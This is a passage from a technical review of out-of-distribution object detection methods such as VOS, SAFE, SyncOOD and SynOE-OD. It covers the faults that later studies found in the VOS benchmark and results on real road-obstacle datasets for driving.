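The last row of Liu and colleagues' results gives the most direct test of virtual outliers in these papers. They trained the SyncOOD classifier on top of a VOS detector as well as a plain one. On VOC, the VOS detector lowered FPR95 by 1.5 points on MS-COCO and 2.1 on OpenImages. On BDD100K, it raised FPR95 by 0.4 and 1.2 points. The paper gives no standard deviations, but three of the four differences are smaller than SAFE's standard deviation between random starts on the same datasets. The fourth, the 1.2-point rise on BDD100K with OpenImages, is more than twice SAFE's standard deviation. Retraining the detector on virtual outliers seems to add little on VOC and nothing on driving data once a separate classifier has image-based outliers to learn from.

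Virtual outliers enter at the last layer, so they can't supply the backbone features that SAFE and SyncOOD rely on. A perturbed or painted image passes through the whole network and therefore provides outlier features at every layer.

VOS still compares well on VOC with MS-COCO. Its AUROC of 88.70% is higher than the 86.52% from painted objects. Among the methods described here that use this detector and no learned model of the features, only outlier exposure with real photographs (90.18%) and SIREN did better. This pair of datasets probably has the most similar pictures, so if SAFE and SyncOOD owe part of their lead to differences between photo collections, that advantage would shrink here.

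SIREN and VOS retrain the detector using only its own training data. SAFE needs only the same data and a perturbed copy of each image. It leaves the detector unchanged, so it can't harm accuracy on the known classes. This is a practical advantage for a carmaker that has already tested and approved a detector.

SyncOOD needs three outside models, all trained on very large datasets that probably contain most of the objects in the test. Liu and colleagues sensibly removed every suggested object that matched a test class, but the remaining suggestions still draw on knowledge that VOS doesn't have, so it is fairer to compare SyncOOD with outlier exposure than with VOS. In practice the outside knowledge is an advantage, since a carmaker has no reason to leave mannequins or scarecrows out of the training data.

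These image generators are made for photographs, so painting objects is harder to apply to other sensors. For laser scans, *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024), like SAFE, trains a small classifier to monitor a frozen detector. *ALOOD* uses no outliers and relies on the features of a model trained on images and text, so its dependence on outside data is in the feature space rather than the training examples.

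## Faults found in the benchmark (2023–2026)

Nearly all comparisons between VOS and its rivals use the benchmark that Du and colleagues built for VOS. This benchmark counts every box on its "unknown" photographs as a mistake. In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) criticised the usual tests of detectors for relying on "improper methods of performing out-of-distribution detection". In slides for the same work, they list VOS among the earlier approaches and call the lack of a unified evaluation the main drawback. Their replacement evaluation covers accuracy, calibration, unknown objects and domain shift together, and lets the detector reject a whole image.

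Domain shift occurs when known objects appear in unfamiliar conditions, such as a car in fog. A good detector should still recognise that car, but should flag a moose on a clear day as unknown. The BDD100K benchmark cannot test these two abilities separately, because its known objects all appear in street scenes and its unknown objects in web photographs. Later critics measured this problem and found two others.

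### Known objects in the "unknown" pictures

In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) checked the benchmark's photographs by hand. Among the pictures used with Pascal VOC, they found 106 that show people or parts of people, 142 that show dining tables and 4 that show other known classes. Together these are at most 252 of the 2,691 pictures (9%), since some may show both people and tables. Many of the tables had been missed because only the spoons, glasses and food on them were labelled.

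The images of people are clear errors, but some of the images counted as showing tables are debatable. Whether a close-up of a plate shows a dining table depends on how one interprets the class. Montoya and colleagues list forks and spoons both as signs of an overlapping class and as objects that merely resemble one.

BDD100K has no table class, so only the people matter there. Montoya and colleagues removed 0.4% of the MS-COCO pictures, leaving 1,873 of 1,880, and 3.7% of the OpenImages pictures, leaving 1,695 of 1,761.

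Wu, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* that up to 13% of the objects in the OOD test sets belong to known classes. They also report that the reverse error occurs and that both errors severely distort published results. Their figure is higher than the previous one, but the two are compatible, because 13% is the maximum across test sets and counts objects rather than pictures, which gives a picture of a crowd far more weight. It is close to the 9% of pictures for VOC but should not be applied to BDD100K.

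Both kinds of error make FPR95 look worse than it should. If the detector correctly labels a person in an "unknown" picture, the benchmark counts that person as an unknown object that passed as known. The reverse error can lower the threshold. As Ammar and colleagues note, many VOC photographs contain unlabelled objects from the 60 MS-COCO classes that VOC lacks. If the detector boxes one of these and gives it a low familiarity score, the threshold has to drop to keep 95% of the supposedly known detections, and more unknown objects pass as known.

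### Pictures without a single box

Montoya and colleagues also counted the pictures on which the detector draws no box at all:

| Training data | Detector | MS-COCO pictures without a box (%) | OpenImages pictures without a box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Plain Faster R-CNN | 35.81 | 27.43 |
| VOC | VOS | 32.58 | 24.08 |
| BDD100K | Plain Faster R-CNN | 45.27 | 59.23 |
| BDD100K | VOS | 40.43 | 53.72 |

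FPR95 and AUROC exclude these pictures, so on BDD100K with OpenImages, the published figures for a plain detector cover only about 720 of the 1,761 pictures.

Du and colleagues report that VOS draws 25% more boxes on unknown objects, but it increases the number of pictures with at least one box by only 9% on MS-COCO and 14% on OpenImages. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) reports that the plain detector draws 2,382 boxes on the MS-COCO pictures, so a 25% increase would be about 600 boxes. Only about 90 more pictures have a box, so most of the extra boxes are probably in pictures that already had one.

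The missing boxes also give the overlooked people more weight. A VOS detector trained on BDD100K draws boxes on about 815 of the OpenImages pictures. If these include all 66 pictures with people, and those pictures have a typical number of boxes, people account for about 8% of the boxes. If 95% of the boxes on people are accepted as known objects, removing them would lower the FPR95 of VOS from 35.5% to about 30%. On MS-COCO, where only seven pictures show people, the change would be well under one percentage point.

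Cleaning did not lower FPR95. Montoya and colleagues ran the VOS detector released by Du and colleagues and measured 49.1% on the cleaned MS-COCO pictures and 38.5% on the cleaned OpenImages pictures. Lee and colleagues ran the released detector on the original pictures and measured 45.9% and 37.0%. Details of the set-up evidently affect FPR95 more than the people left in the original pictures do, so the overlap is a minor fault on BDD100K.

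### Measures that count missed objects

To include unknown objects that the detector did not box, Montoya and colleagues borrowed measures from open-set detection that use the objects' labelled positions. A box matches an object if their overlap, as defined for training the region proposal network, is at least 0.5. For each unknown object, the detector either boxes it and flags it as unknown, boxes it and gives it a known class, or misses it.

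- Unknown recall is the share of labelled unknown objects that the detector boxes and flags.
- Normalised open-set error is the share that it boxes and gives a known class.
- Unknown precision is the share of "unknown" boxes that match a labelled unknown object.
- Average precision on unknowns combines precision and recall over all thresholds, as mAP does for known classes.

Suppose 100 unknown objects have labels. The detector boxes 40 of them, flags 25 as unknown and classifies the other 15 as cars or pedestrians. It also draws 10 "unknown" boxes that match no labelled object. Recall is 25%, the open-set error is 15% and precision is 25/35, or 71%. FPR95, which leaves out the 60 objects the detector missed, would be 15/50, or 30%.

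These measures depend on complete labels. For example, precision falls if the detector correctly flags an unlabelled billboard. FPR95 and AUROC do not have this weakness, so Montoya and colleagues recommend using both kinds of measure.

They also sorted the pictures for VOC into "near" and "far" groups by how much the unknown objects resemble known classes. The near group includes zebras, which resemble horses, and laptops, which resemble televisions. They added more pictures to both groups and checked them by hand. For BDD100K they kept a single group and called it "farther", because its street scenes differ more from the test photographs than VOC's images do, as measured with CLIP image features.

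The table compares the plain detector and VOS, both using the energy score. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of accurately boxed unknown objects that are classified as known. All figures are percentages.

| Pictures | Detector | FPR95 | AUROC | Precision | Average precision | Recall | Open-set error | Boxed unknowns that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
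| MS-COCO, near | Plain | 45.5 | 86.5 | 75.9 | 22.3 | 24.8 | 16.0 | 39 |
| MS-COCO, near | VOS | 44.6 | 90.0 | 72.1 | 21.5 | 24.6 | 20.5 | 45 |
| MS-COCO, far | Plain | 56.2 | 82.3 | 66.3 | 8.0 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 50 |
| MS-COCO, far | VOS | 44.9 | 89.1 | 55.6 | 8.3 | 11.3 | 9.6 | 46 |
| OpenImages, near | Plain | 57.9 | 81.5 | 73.6 | 12.9 | 15.2 | 18.1 | 54 |
| OpenImages, near | VOS | 60.0 | 84.4 | 64.1 | 10.3 | 12.8 | 22.3 | 64 |
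| OpenImages, far | Plain | 52.6 | 81.8 | 70.1 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 47 |
| OpenImages, far | VOS | 49.1 | 86.0 | 67.3 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 6.3 | 47 |
| MS-COCO, farther | Plain | 64.4 | 72.4 | 22.9 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 40 |
| MS-COCO, farther | VOS | 49.1 | 84.8 | 26.7 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 1.8 | 28 |
| OpenImages, farther | Plain | 60.3 | 73.3 | 22.1 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 15 |
| OpenImages, farther | VOS | 38.5 | 88.1 | 26.2 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 10 |

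On the driving data, both detectors produce no detection for more than 90% of the labelled unknown objects, since recall and open-set error add up to only 4% or 5% for the plain detector and 6% or 7% for VOS. VOS raises recall by a relative 57% on MS-COCO and 65% on OpenImages, close to Du and colleagues' report that it rejects 63% more. The open-set error hardly changes. As the earlier estimates from box counts suggested, VOS mostly adds boxes marked "unknown" and does little to reduce the number of unknown objects detected as known classes.

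For VOC, the result depends on how similar the unknown objects are to the known classes. On the near pictures, VOS gives a known class to more unknown objects than the plain detector does, although its AUROC is about three points better. This is partly because VOS draws boxes around more of them, but a larger share of the boxed objects also passes as known. VOS should prevent errors such as mistaking a zebra for a horse, so this is a poor result. However, it comes from one released detector on each dataset, and Montoya and colleagues give no standard deviations.

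Detectors find unknown objects more easily when the objects resemble known classes, but are also more likely to mistake them for those classes. Image classifiers show only the second effect because they don't locate objects. Some of the low recall on images whose objects are less like the known classes is harmless, since these are everyday photographs and a driving detector doesn't need to find objects such as forks.

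The figures would mean more if the unknown objects were things a car should notice. Ammar and colleagues tried to ensure this with OpenImagesRoad, a set of 228,153 pictures, each showing a vehicle or street sign and no indoor objects. Its unknown objects belong to 113 rarer classes within the same broad categories as its 50 known classes. Training excludes the pictures with unknown objects, so the detector cannot have learned to treat those objects as background.

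### YOLOv8 and RT-DETR

Montoya and colleagues ran the same tests on YOLOv8, a fast one-stage detector, and RT-DETR, a fast transformer-based one. The energy score works badly on both. The table reports a Mahalanobis-type score on features taken from the backbone for YOLOv8 and the ordinary Mahalanobis score for RT-DETR. All figures are percentages.

| Pictures | YOLOv8, recall | YOLOv8, open-set error | RT-DETR, recall | RT-DETR, open-set error |
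|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO, near | 18.8 | 24.9 | 22.8 | 0.9 |
| MS-COCO, far | 12.7 | 11.4 | 6.6 | 0.7 |
| OpenImages, near | 8.2 | 26.9 | 24.8 | 6.0 |
| OpenImages, far | 7.0 | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.9 |
| MS-COCO, farther | 4.8 | 0.1 | 25.0 | 0.2 |
| OpenImages, farther | 4.7 | 0.0 | 14.9 | 0.0 |

YOLOv8 finds about as few unknown objects as Faster R-CNN. RT-DETR looks much better, especially on the driving data, but Montoya and colleagues started from a version already trained on MS-COCO, which has labels for zebras, laptops and many of the other "unknown" objects. That training set may also include some of the test pictures, because the pictures added to the near and far groups came from the training sets of MS-COCO and OpenImages. The RT-DETR results are therefore weak evidence of how well a detector finds objects it has never encountered.

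### Finding unknown objects or checking boxes

Du and colleagues can fairly answer the criticism about ignored objects by pointing out that they set out only to check the boxes that the detector draws. If the detector draws no box around a deer, that is not a fault in VOS. Montoya and colleagues agree that this is the role of such methods, which they call a monitoring function for the detector. They see the detector itself as the main bottleneck, because it has learned to ignore unlabelled objects and then discards boxes with low confidence. Lowering the confidence threshold would give methods such as VOS more boxes to check.

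Critics of the benchmark disagree on what a detector should do with an unknown object. Wu and colleagues train the detector to draw no box on it. They fine-tune the detector to assign lower objectness to artificial objects that resemble the known classes, and report 91% fewer false detections from a YOLO model on BDD100K. A detector that never drew a box on an unknown object would have an unknown recall of zero. That is acceptable if the car has another way to detect obstacles, such as a laser scanner, but dangerous if it relies on the camera's boxes alone.

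The reply applies only to the ignored objects. The last column of the comparison between VOS and the plain detector counts only unknown objects that have a box, which are the ones VOS is meant to recognise. By this measure, VOS does better than the plain detector on driving data, about the same on the far images and worse on the near ones.

A detector can have a near-perfect AUROC and still find almost no unknown objects. When Montoya and colleagues replaced the energy score with one based on features from the region proposal network, the plain BDD100K detector's AUROC rose from 72.4% to 96.6% on MS-COCO and from 73.3% to 97.7% on OpenImages. Recall rose only from 3.0% to 4.2% on MS-COCO and stayed at 3.4% on OpenImages. Across all their experiments, the old measures correlated moderately with recall, open-set error and average precision (0.56 to 0.70 in absolute value) but not with precision.

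### Does the score respond to the object or the scene?

A score based only on whether an image looked like dashboard camera footage would do very well on the BDD100K benchmark, because the known objects appear in street scenes and the unknown objects in web photographs. It would be useless on a real road, where an unknown object such as a moose would also appear in a street scene.

Even the position of a box helps separate known objects from unknown ones. Using Deformable DETR, Lee and colleagues found that only 2.7% of the known detections on BDD100K touch the edge of the picture, compared with 31.7% of detections on MS-COCO pictures and 33.8% on OpenImages pictures. Rejecting every box at the edge, without looking inside it, gives an AUROC of about 65%. Box size is probably a stronger cue. With Faster R-CNN, 89% of the known boxes on BDD100K fall into the smallest of four size levels, against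 20% on VOC, whose photographs are closer to the test pictures.

Lee and colleagues ran two checks to find out which scores depend on more than the object. In the first, they paired each detection with a background box of the same size in the same picture, placed where it overlapped no detection. A score that depends only on the object should not separate background boxes in pictures of known objects from those in pictures of unknown objects, so its AUROC on these boxes should be 50%. In the second, which they ran only for VOC, they replaced the known objects from VOC photographs with objects of the same classes from MS-COCO photographs, so that known and unknown objects came from the same collection. The AUROC of a score that depends only on the object should stay the same after this change.

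The last column of the table gives the highest rejection rate for known objects in any group of boxes when the overall rate is 5%. Boxes in a group have the same size level and the same contact with the edge. PLUM, Lee and colleagues' own score, is a Mahalanobis distance in the last stage of the backbone that compares each box only with known boxes from its own group.

| Score | Background AUROC, distance from 50% (BDD100K, MS-COCO) | Background AUROC, distance from 50% (BDD100K, OpenImages) | Change in AUROC with known objects from MS-COCO (VOC) | Largest rejection rate in a group (BDD100K, %) |
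|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 13.7 | 15.4 | −1.2 | 52.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 14.4 | 26.7 | +3.4 | 13.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 7.9 | 4.2 | −2.0 | 22.7 |
| VOS | 12.8 | 13.1 | +0.1 | 66.8 |
| SAFE | 43.3 | 43.5 | −28.4 | 24.1 |
| PLUM | 3.7 | 5.9 | −0.6 | 5.8 |

SAFE fails both checks. It separates background boxes almost perfectly, and its AUROC on VOC drops from 79% to about 50%, which is chance level, when the known objects also come from MS-COCO. This confirms the suspicion that its small classifier, trained to detect faint changes in pixel values, recognises which photo collection an image comes from. SAFE's large lead over VOS on BDD100K is therefore poor evidence that it recognises unknown objects better.

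VOS does much better. Its AUROC on VOC doesn't depend on where the known objects come from. On BDD100K it separates background boxes to some extent, but the published figures give only the distance from 50%, so this effect could favour VOS or work against it. If it favours VOS, the background alone would give an AUROC of about 63%, compared with 86.5% to 88.7% for the actual detections in the same experiments. The check is also imperfect, because a "background" box in a web photograph may cover an unknown object that the detector ignored.

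Lee and colleagues also cite *Incremental Object-Based Novelty Detection with Feedback Loop* (2023) as finding that the advantage of VOS largely disappears when known and unknown objects both come from MS-COCO. Lee and colleagues' own check does not reproduce this. VOS leads the energy score by about six points of AUROC on the original VOC test, and the lead would grow slightly with known objects from MS-COCO. However, the check includes only known objects that the detector labelled correctly, which may make the task easier. It remains unclear how much of the advantage would remain in other set-ups.

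VOS has the worst figure in the last column, rejecting two-thirds of the objects in at least one group of known boxes on BDD100K. This barely shows in FPR95 because most of the boxes are small and away from the edge. The two groups with the largest boxes, which mostly show nearby objects, hold only about 600 of the 206,339 known detections. Rejecting all of them would raise the overall rejection rate by only 0.3 points.

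PLUM's good result is a reason not to dismiss the benchmark altogether. PLUM removes most of the help that box size and edges give and barely separates background boxes on BDD100K, yet its AUROC there is 95.1% with MS-COCO and 97.5% with OpenImages. Some of the difference between known and unknown detections must therefore come from the objects themselves. PLUM also needs neither outliers nor training, and it beats VOS by almost nine points of AUROC on both test sets.

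A direct test for driving would also take the unknown objects from street scenes. The closest published result is from the STUD experiments, where Du and colleagues tested detectors trained on BDD100K against unknown objects from both nuImages and MS-COCO. Every method had a higher FPR95 on nuImages, and STUD's advantage over the energy score was much smaller there. These results would be expected if the change of scene had made unknown objects easier to detect in MS-COCO.

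The drop could have other causes. Unknown objects on the road may look more like the labelled road users than a pizza does, and some, such as traffic cones, also appear without labels in the training video. Comparing known and unknown objects that both come from nuImages would distinguish between these explanations, as Lee and colleagues' second check did for VOC. Du and colleagues did not run VOS on nuImages.

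## A test on real road obstacles (2026)

Ilyas and colleagues, at Osnabrück University and the automotive supplier Aptiv, tested VOS on unknown objects in real street scenes. They retrained it on nuImages. In one dataset of road obstacles, it found 16 of the 557 obstacles.

### A correct box around each object

The scoring rules come from Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *OoDIS*, a benchmark for finding unknown objects in street scenes. They labelled each unknown object separately, so a flock of thirty sheep counts as thirty objects. A detector gets credit for an object only if it puts a box around it and labels the box "unknown".

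The main measure is average precision (AP) on this single class, averaged over ten minimum overlaps between the box and the object, from 50% to 95%. Unlike FPR95, AP falls when the detector draws no box around an object.

The overlap rule penalises the same position error more heavily on small objects. If a box of the right size lies 5 pixels too far to the left, its overlap with a 100-pixel-wide object is 90%, which satisfies nine of the ten requirements. For a 20-pixel-wide object, the overlap is 60%, which satisfies only three.

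Ilyas and colleagues compared VOS with other detectors on three datasets:

| Dataset | Test images | Unknown objects | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 412 | 557 | Bottles, stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on roads, by day, at night and in snow |
| RoadAnomaly | 100 | 739 | Web pictures, mostly of large animals, some in dense flocks |
| LostAndFound | 1,203 | 1,928 | Small hazards placed on roads at five locations |

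The first two belong to the OoDIS benchmark, which includes only 275 relabelled images from LostAndFound. But Ilyas and colleagues report their counts for the larger dataset.

In RoadObstacle, everything outside the drivable area is an "ignore" region, where boxes don't affect the detector's score. RoadAnomaly has no such rule, so a box labelled "unknown" on an ordinary parked car counts as a false positive.

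### VOS against a detector that calls everything unknown

The detectors learned seven known classes from nuImages: car, truck, bus, trailer, motorcycle, bicycle and pedestrian. Ilyas and colleagues removed the dataset's labels for traffic cones and barriers, so these objects counted as background during training.

The baseline is a detector trained only on the known classes, and every box it draws counts as "unknown". SynOE-OD is Ilyas and colleagues' own method. Recall and precision in the table are calculated from the counts.

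| Dataset | Method | Found | False boxes | Missed | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | AP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | Known classes only | 142 | 144 | 415 | 25.5 | 49.7 | 11.3 |
| RoadObstacle | VOS | 16 | 17 | 541 | 2.9 | 48.5 | 1.4 |
| RoadObstacle | SynOE-OD | 474 | 471 | 83 | 85.1 | 50.2 | 47.6 |
| RoadAnomaly | Known classes only | 445 | 6,772 | 286 | 60.9 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
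| RoadAnomaly | VOS | 291 | 2,359 | 440 | 39.8 | 11.0 | 2.2 |
| RoadAnomaly | SynOE-OD | 419 | 1,222 | 312 | 57.3 | 25.5 | 25.2 |
| LostAndFound | Known classes only | 553 | 3,932 | 1,375 | 28.7 | 12.3 | 5.4 |
| LostAndFound | VOS | 334 | 921 | 1,594 | 17.3 | 26.6 | 2.1 |
| LostAndFound | SynOE-OD | 1,245 | 2,565 | 683 | 64.6 | 32.7 | 29.8 |

The paper has a few small inconsistencies. It lists SynOE-OD's recall on RoadObstacle as 85.2%, and its RoadAnomaly counts add up to 731 objects instead of 739. The text also reports five times as many false boxes on RoadAnomaly for the baseline as for VOS, but the ratio calculated from the counts is 2.9.

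On RoadObstacle, the baseline found nine times as many objects as VOS with about the same precision. A stricter confidence threshold for VOS would not easily explain this, since stricter thresholds normally raise precision. On the other two datasets, VOS found fewer objects than the baseline but was about twice as precise. VOS and the baseline have nearly the same AP on RoadAnomaly, so a difference in thresholds could explain most of the gap in recall there.

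An AP of 1% or 2% is not unusual for this task. Nekrasov and colleagues tested three methods designed to outline unknown objects in images. The best, UGainS, had an AP of 8.1% on RoadObstacle and 11.7% on RoadAnomaly. The second-best, Mask2Anomaly, had 1.3% and 1.4%.

### How much of this is due to VOS

The baseline treats every detection as an unknown object, whatever class it assigns, so a sleigh labelled as a car counts as found. Its recall therefore measures only whether a box exists. The baseline would be useless in a car because it also treats every real pedestrian as unknown. Its false boxes on RoadAnomaly probably include many correct detections of cars and people.

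But the baseline shows the limit of any method that only checks boxes. Even a perfect uncertainty head could flag at most 25.5% of the objects in RoadObstacle, because the detector draws no accurate box around the rest. The same problem appeared in the pictures where Faster R-CNN drew no boxes.

VOS can miss an object either because the detector draws no accurate box or because the head accepts the box as known. The counts don't separate these two causes, so they don't establish Ilyas and colleagues' conclusion that VOS "barely proposes boxes". VOS would also end up with 16 obstacles if it boxed 40 and accepted 24 of them as known. On RoadAnomaly, it has 2,650 "unknown" boxes on 100 pictures, so it does propose many boxes there.

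Neither the paper nor its appendix states which detector VOS used, the confidence threshold for its boxes, or how its scores were converted into "unknown" labels. All three could change the result a lot. For example, discarding low-confidence boxes before scoring would limit AP as well as recall, because objects left without a box count as missed.

The detectors may also differ in their pretraining. The baseline and SynOE-OD apparently both use DINO-DETR, a transformer-based detector, starting from weights already trained on MS-COCO. That dataset has labels for bottles, teddy bears and sheep, so the detector had learned to find some of the "unknown" objects before it was trained on nuImages. The paper doesn't say whether VOS had the same advantage.

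Nekrasov and colleagues note that LostAndFound also labels some children and bicycles as anomalies, although pedestrians and bicycles are known classes here. *On the Potential of Open-Vocabulary Models for Object Detection* (Ilyas, Freeman and Rottmann, 2024) reports that the unknown objects at one of the five locations are people, and its counts for that location add up to 203. If the 2026 test kept these people, a VOS detector that correctly recognised them would have been scored as missing 203 unknown objects, while the baseline would have got credit for every person it boxed. The baseline found only 219 more objects than VOS on this dataset, so the labels could account for much of its lead.

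None of these problems with LostAndFound affects RoadObstacle, where VOS did worst. However, the result comes from a single retraining by researchers with a rival method, and they give no standard deviation for VOS. The test also requires VOS to find unknown objects that the detector overlooks, which it was not designed to do.

### Other runs on driving data

The 2024 study had already tested VOS on RoadObstacle, using a detector trained on BDD100K. That test and the 2026 one cover the same 557 objects, so their scores can be compared. The two studies are not independent, because two of the 2024 study's three authors also worked on the 2026 paper.

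| Method | Found | False boxes | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | AP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS, trained on BDD100K | 56 | 91 | 10.1 | 38.1 | 2.2 |
| YOLOv8, trained on MS-COCO | 412 | 3,994 | 74.0 | 9.4 | 21.5 |
| Grounding DINO, two prompts | 457 | 350 | 82.0 | 56.6 | 48.5 |

VOS found 3.5 times as many objects here as in 2026, so the training data and set-up matter. Its recall was still less than half that of the 2026 baseline. Montoya and colleagues measured low recall on web photographs, which is more independent evidence that VOS finds few unknown objects, though those pictures matter less for driving.

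YOLOv8, an ordinary detector with 80 known classes from MS-COCO and no training on outliers, drew boxes around most of the obstacles but also drew almost 4,000 false boxes. A longer list of training classes may therefore help a detector find unfamiliar objects more than virtual outliers do, although the detectors and probably their thresholds differ too.

The *LS-VOS* experiments, by researchers at Ulm University and BMW, instead tested the ability to reject "ghost" detections, such as roadside bushes boxed as pedestrians. *LS-VOS* includes a version of VOS built into a laser-scan detector and trained on KITTI. A box counted as a ghost if it didn't overlap enough with any labelled object, so a badly placed box on a real car also counted.

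| Training outliers | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (detector's own confidence) | 32.34 | 94.04 |
| Known features plus noise | 33.23 | 93.79 |
| Random noise | 29.00 | 94.78 |
| VOS | 28.35 | 95.07 |
| Mixtures of known and ghost features | 27.91 | 95.08 |
| LS-VOS | 26.47 | 95.50 |

VOS lowered FPR95 by four points without reducing accuracy on the known classes, so its benefit in checking bounding boxes extends to another sensor. But random noise gave most of that improvement. The fitted Gaussians added only 0.65 points, which could be chance, as the study reports no standard deviations. The researchers' own rival method performed best.

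### Painting unknown objects and checking their boxes

SynOE-OD trains the detector to find unknown objects as well as to recognise them. It prepares its training images in three stages.

1. ChatGPT lists objects that would be unusual in a street scene. The final list has 90 entries, including penguins, sofas, tyres and cardboard.
2. Stable Diffusion paints one of these objects over a known object or onto an empty part of the road.
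3. Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, checks the result. Such a detector takes text as well as an image and looks for whatever the text names.

To check whether Stable Diffusion has replaced a car with a penguin, for example, the program gives Grounding DINO the edited patch and the words "penguin" and "car". If Grounding DINO finds a penguin, the program draws a tight box around it and labels it as unknown. If it finds a car, Stable Diffusion has painted another car instead, so the program restores the original image and label. This happened for 1,307 of the 9,952 cars that the program tried to replace. If Grounding DINO finds neither, the program discards the box.

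The finished nuImages set has 10,702 images, with 82,197 known objects and 15,604 painted ones. The detector trains on both kinds of object, with one extra class for all unknown objects, and needs no uncertainty head.

Tightening the original boxes raised AP from 1.3% to 46.9% on RoadObstacle and from 1.9% to 29.3% on LostAndFound. A detector trained on loose boxes presumably learns to draw loose boxes, which fail the overlap rule even when they contain the right object. AP can therefore be close to zero for a detector that notices most obstacles, even though its loose boxes might be enough for a car to brake reasonably.

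Another experiment confirms that a detector learns to ignore objects similar to those left unlabelled in its training images. Ilyas and colleagues left 2,741 painted objects in the images but removed their labels, and AP on RoadAnomaly fell from 26.0% to 20.0%. When they removed the objects as well, AP was 25.8%, so the missing labels caused the drop rather than the smaller number of examples. An unlabelled dog or billboard in an ordinary driving dataset probably has the same effect.

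Twenty of the 90 kinds of object also appear in the test sets, but this overlap explains little of SynOE-OD's result. With DINO-DETR, removing these twenty lowered AP by at most 1.5 points on any dataset, while removing twenty other kinds lowered it by at most 0.5.

The trade-off was slightly lower accuracy on known classes, with a mAP of 40.6%, compared with 42.0% for VOS and 42.2% for the baseline. In a separate comparison of SynOE-OD with a baseline, AP fell most for bicycles (3.5 points) and trailers (3.2 points). Both classes are rare in the dataset, and some of their examples had been painted over. AP for pedestrians fell by 0.9 points.

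SynOE-OD's lead over VOS is far too large to be due to tuning, but its lead over simpler alternatives depends on the underlying detector. On RoadObstacle, Grounding DINO with two text prompts found 457 objects, almost as many as the 474 found by the version of SynOE-OD compared with VOS, and it had fewer false boxes and a slightly higher AP. SynOE-OD did clearly better when Ilyas and colleagues applied it to Grounding DINO (AP 54.3%) or to DINO-DETR with a larger backbone (56.5%). Both methods benefited from some tuning on the test datasets. The 2024 study chose different prompts for each dataset, and the 2026 study compared training settings by their results on the test datasets.

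### Why the extra class worked here

An extra class for unknown objects had failed with virtual outliers, most clearly on Pascal VOC. The most likely reason for the difference is the outliers. Virtual outliers barely differ from ordinary draws. A painted penguin differs from a car in its pixels, so the backbone can learn features that separate the two. Grounding DINO's check also removes most cases where the "outlier" is really another car.

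Unlike a virtual outlier, a painted object has a position and a box, so the detector learns to locate it the same way it learns to locate cars and pedestrians. This probably explains most of SynOE-OD's gain on RoadObstacle, where the detector trained only on known classes failed to draw an accurate box around three-quarters of the objects.

The two experiments also differ in their detectors and in what they measured. Du and colleagues used Faster R-CNN and measured how well it separated known from unknown detections, while Ilyas and colleagues used a transformer with separate pre-training and measured how many objects it found. A fairer comparison would train one detector twice on the same painted objects, once with an extra class and once with an uncertainty head. Dream-Box, which had poor results, comes closest to the uncertainty-head version, but it had no comparable check on the painted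 objects.
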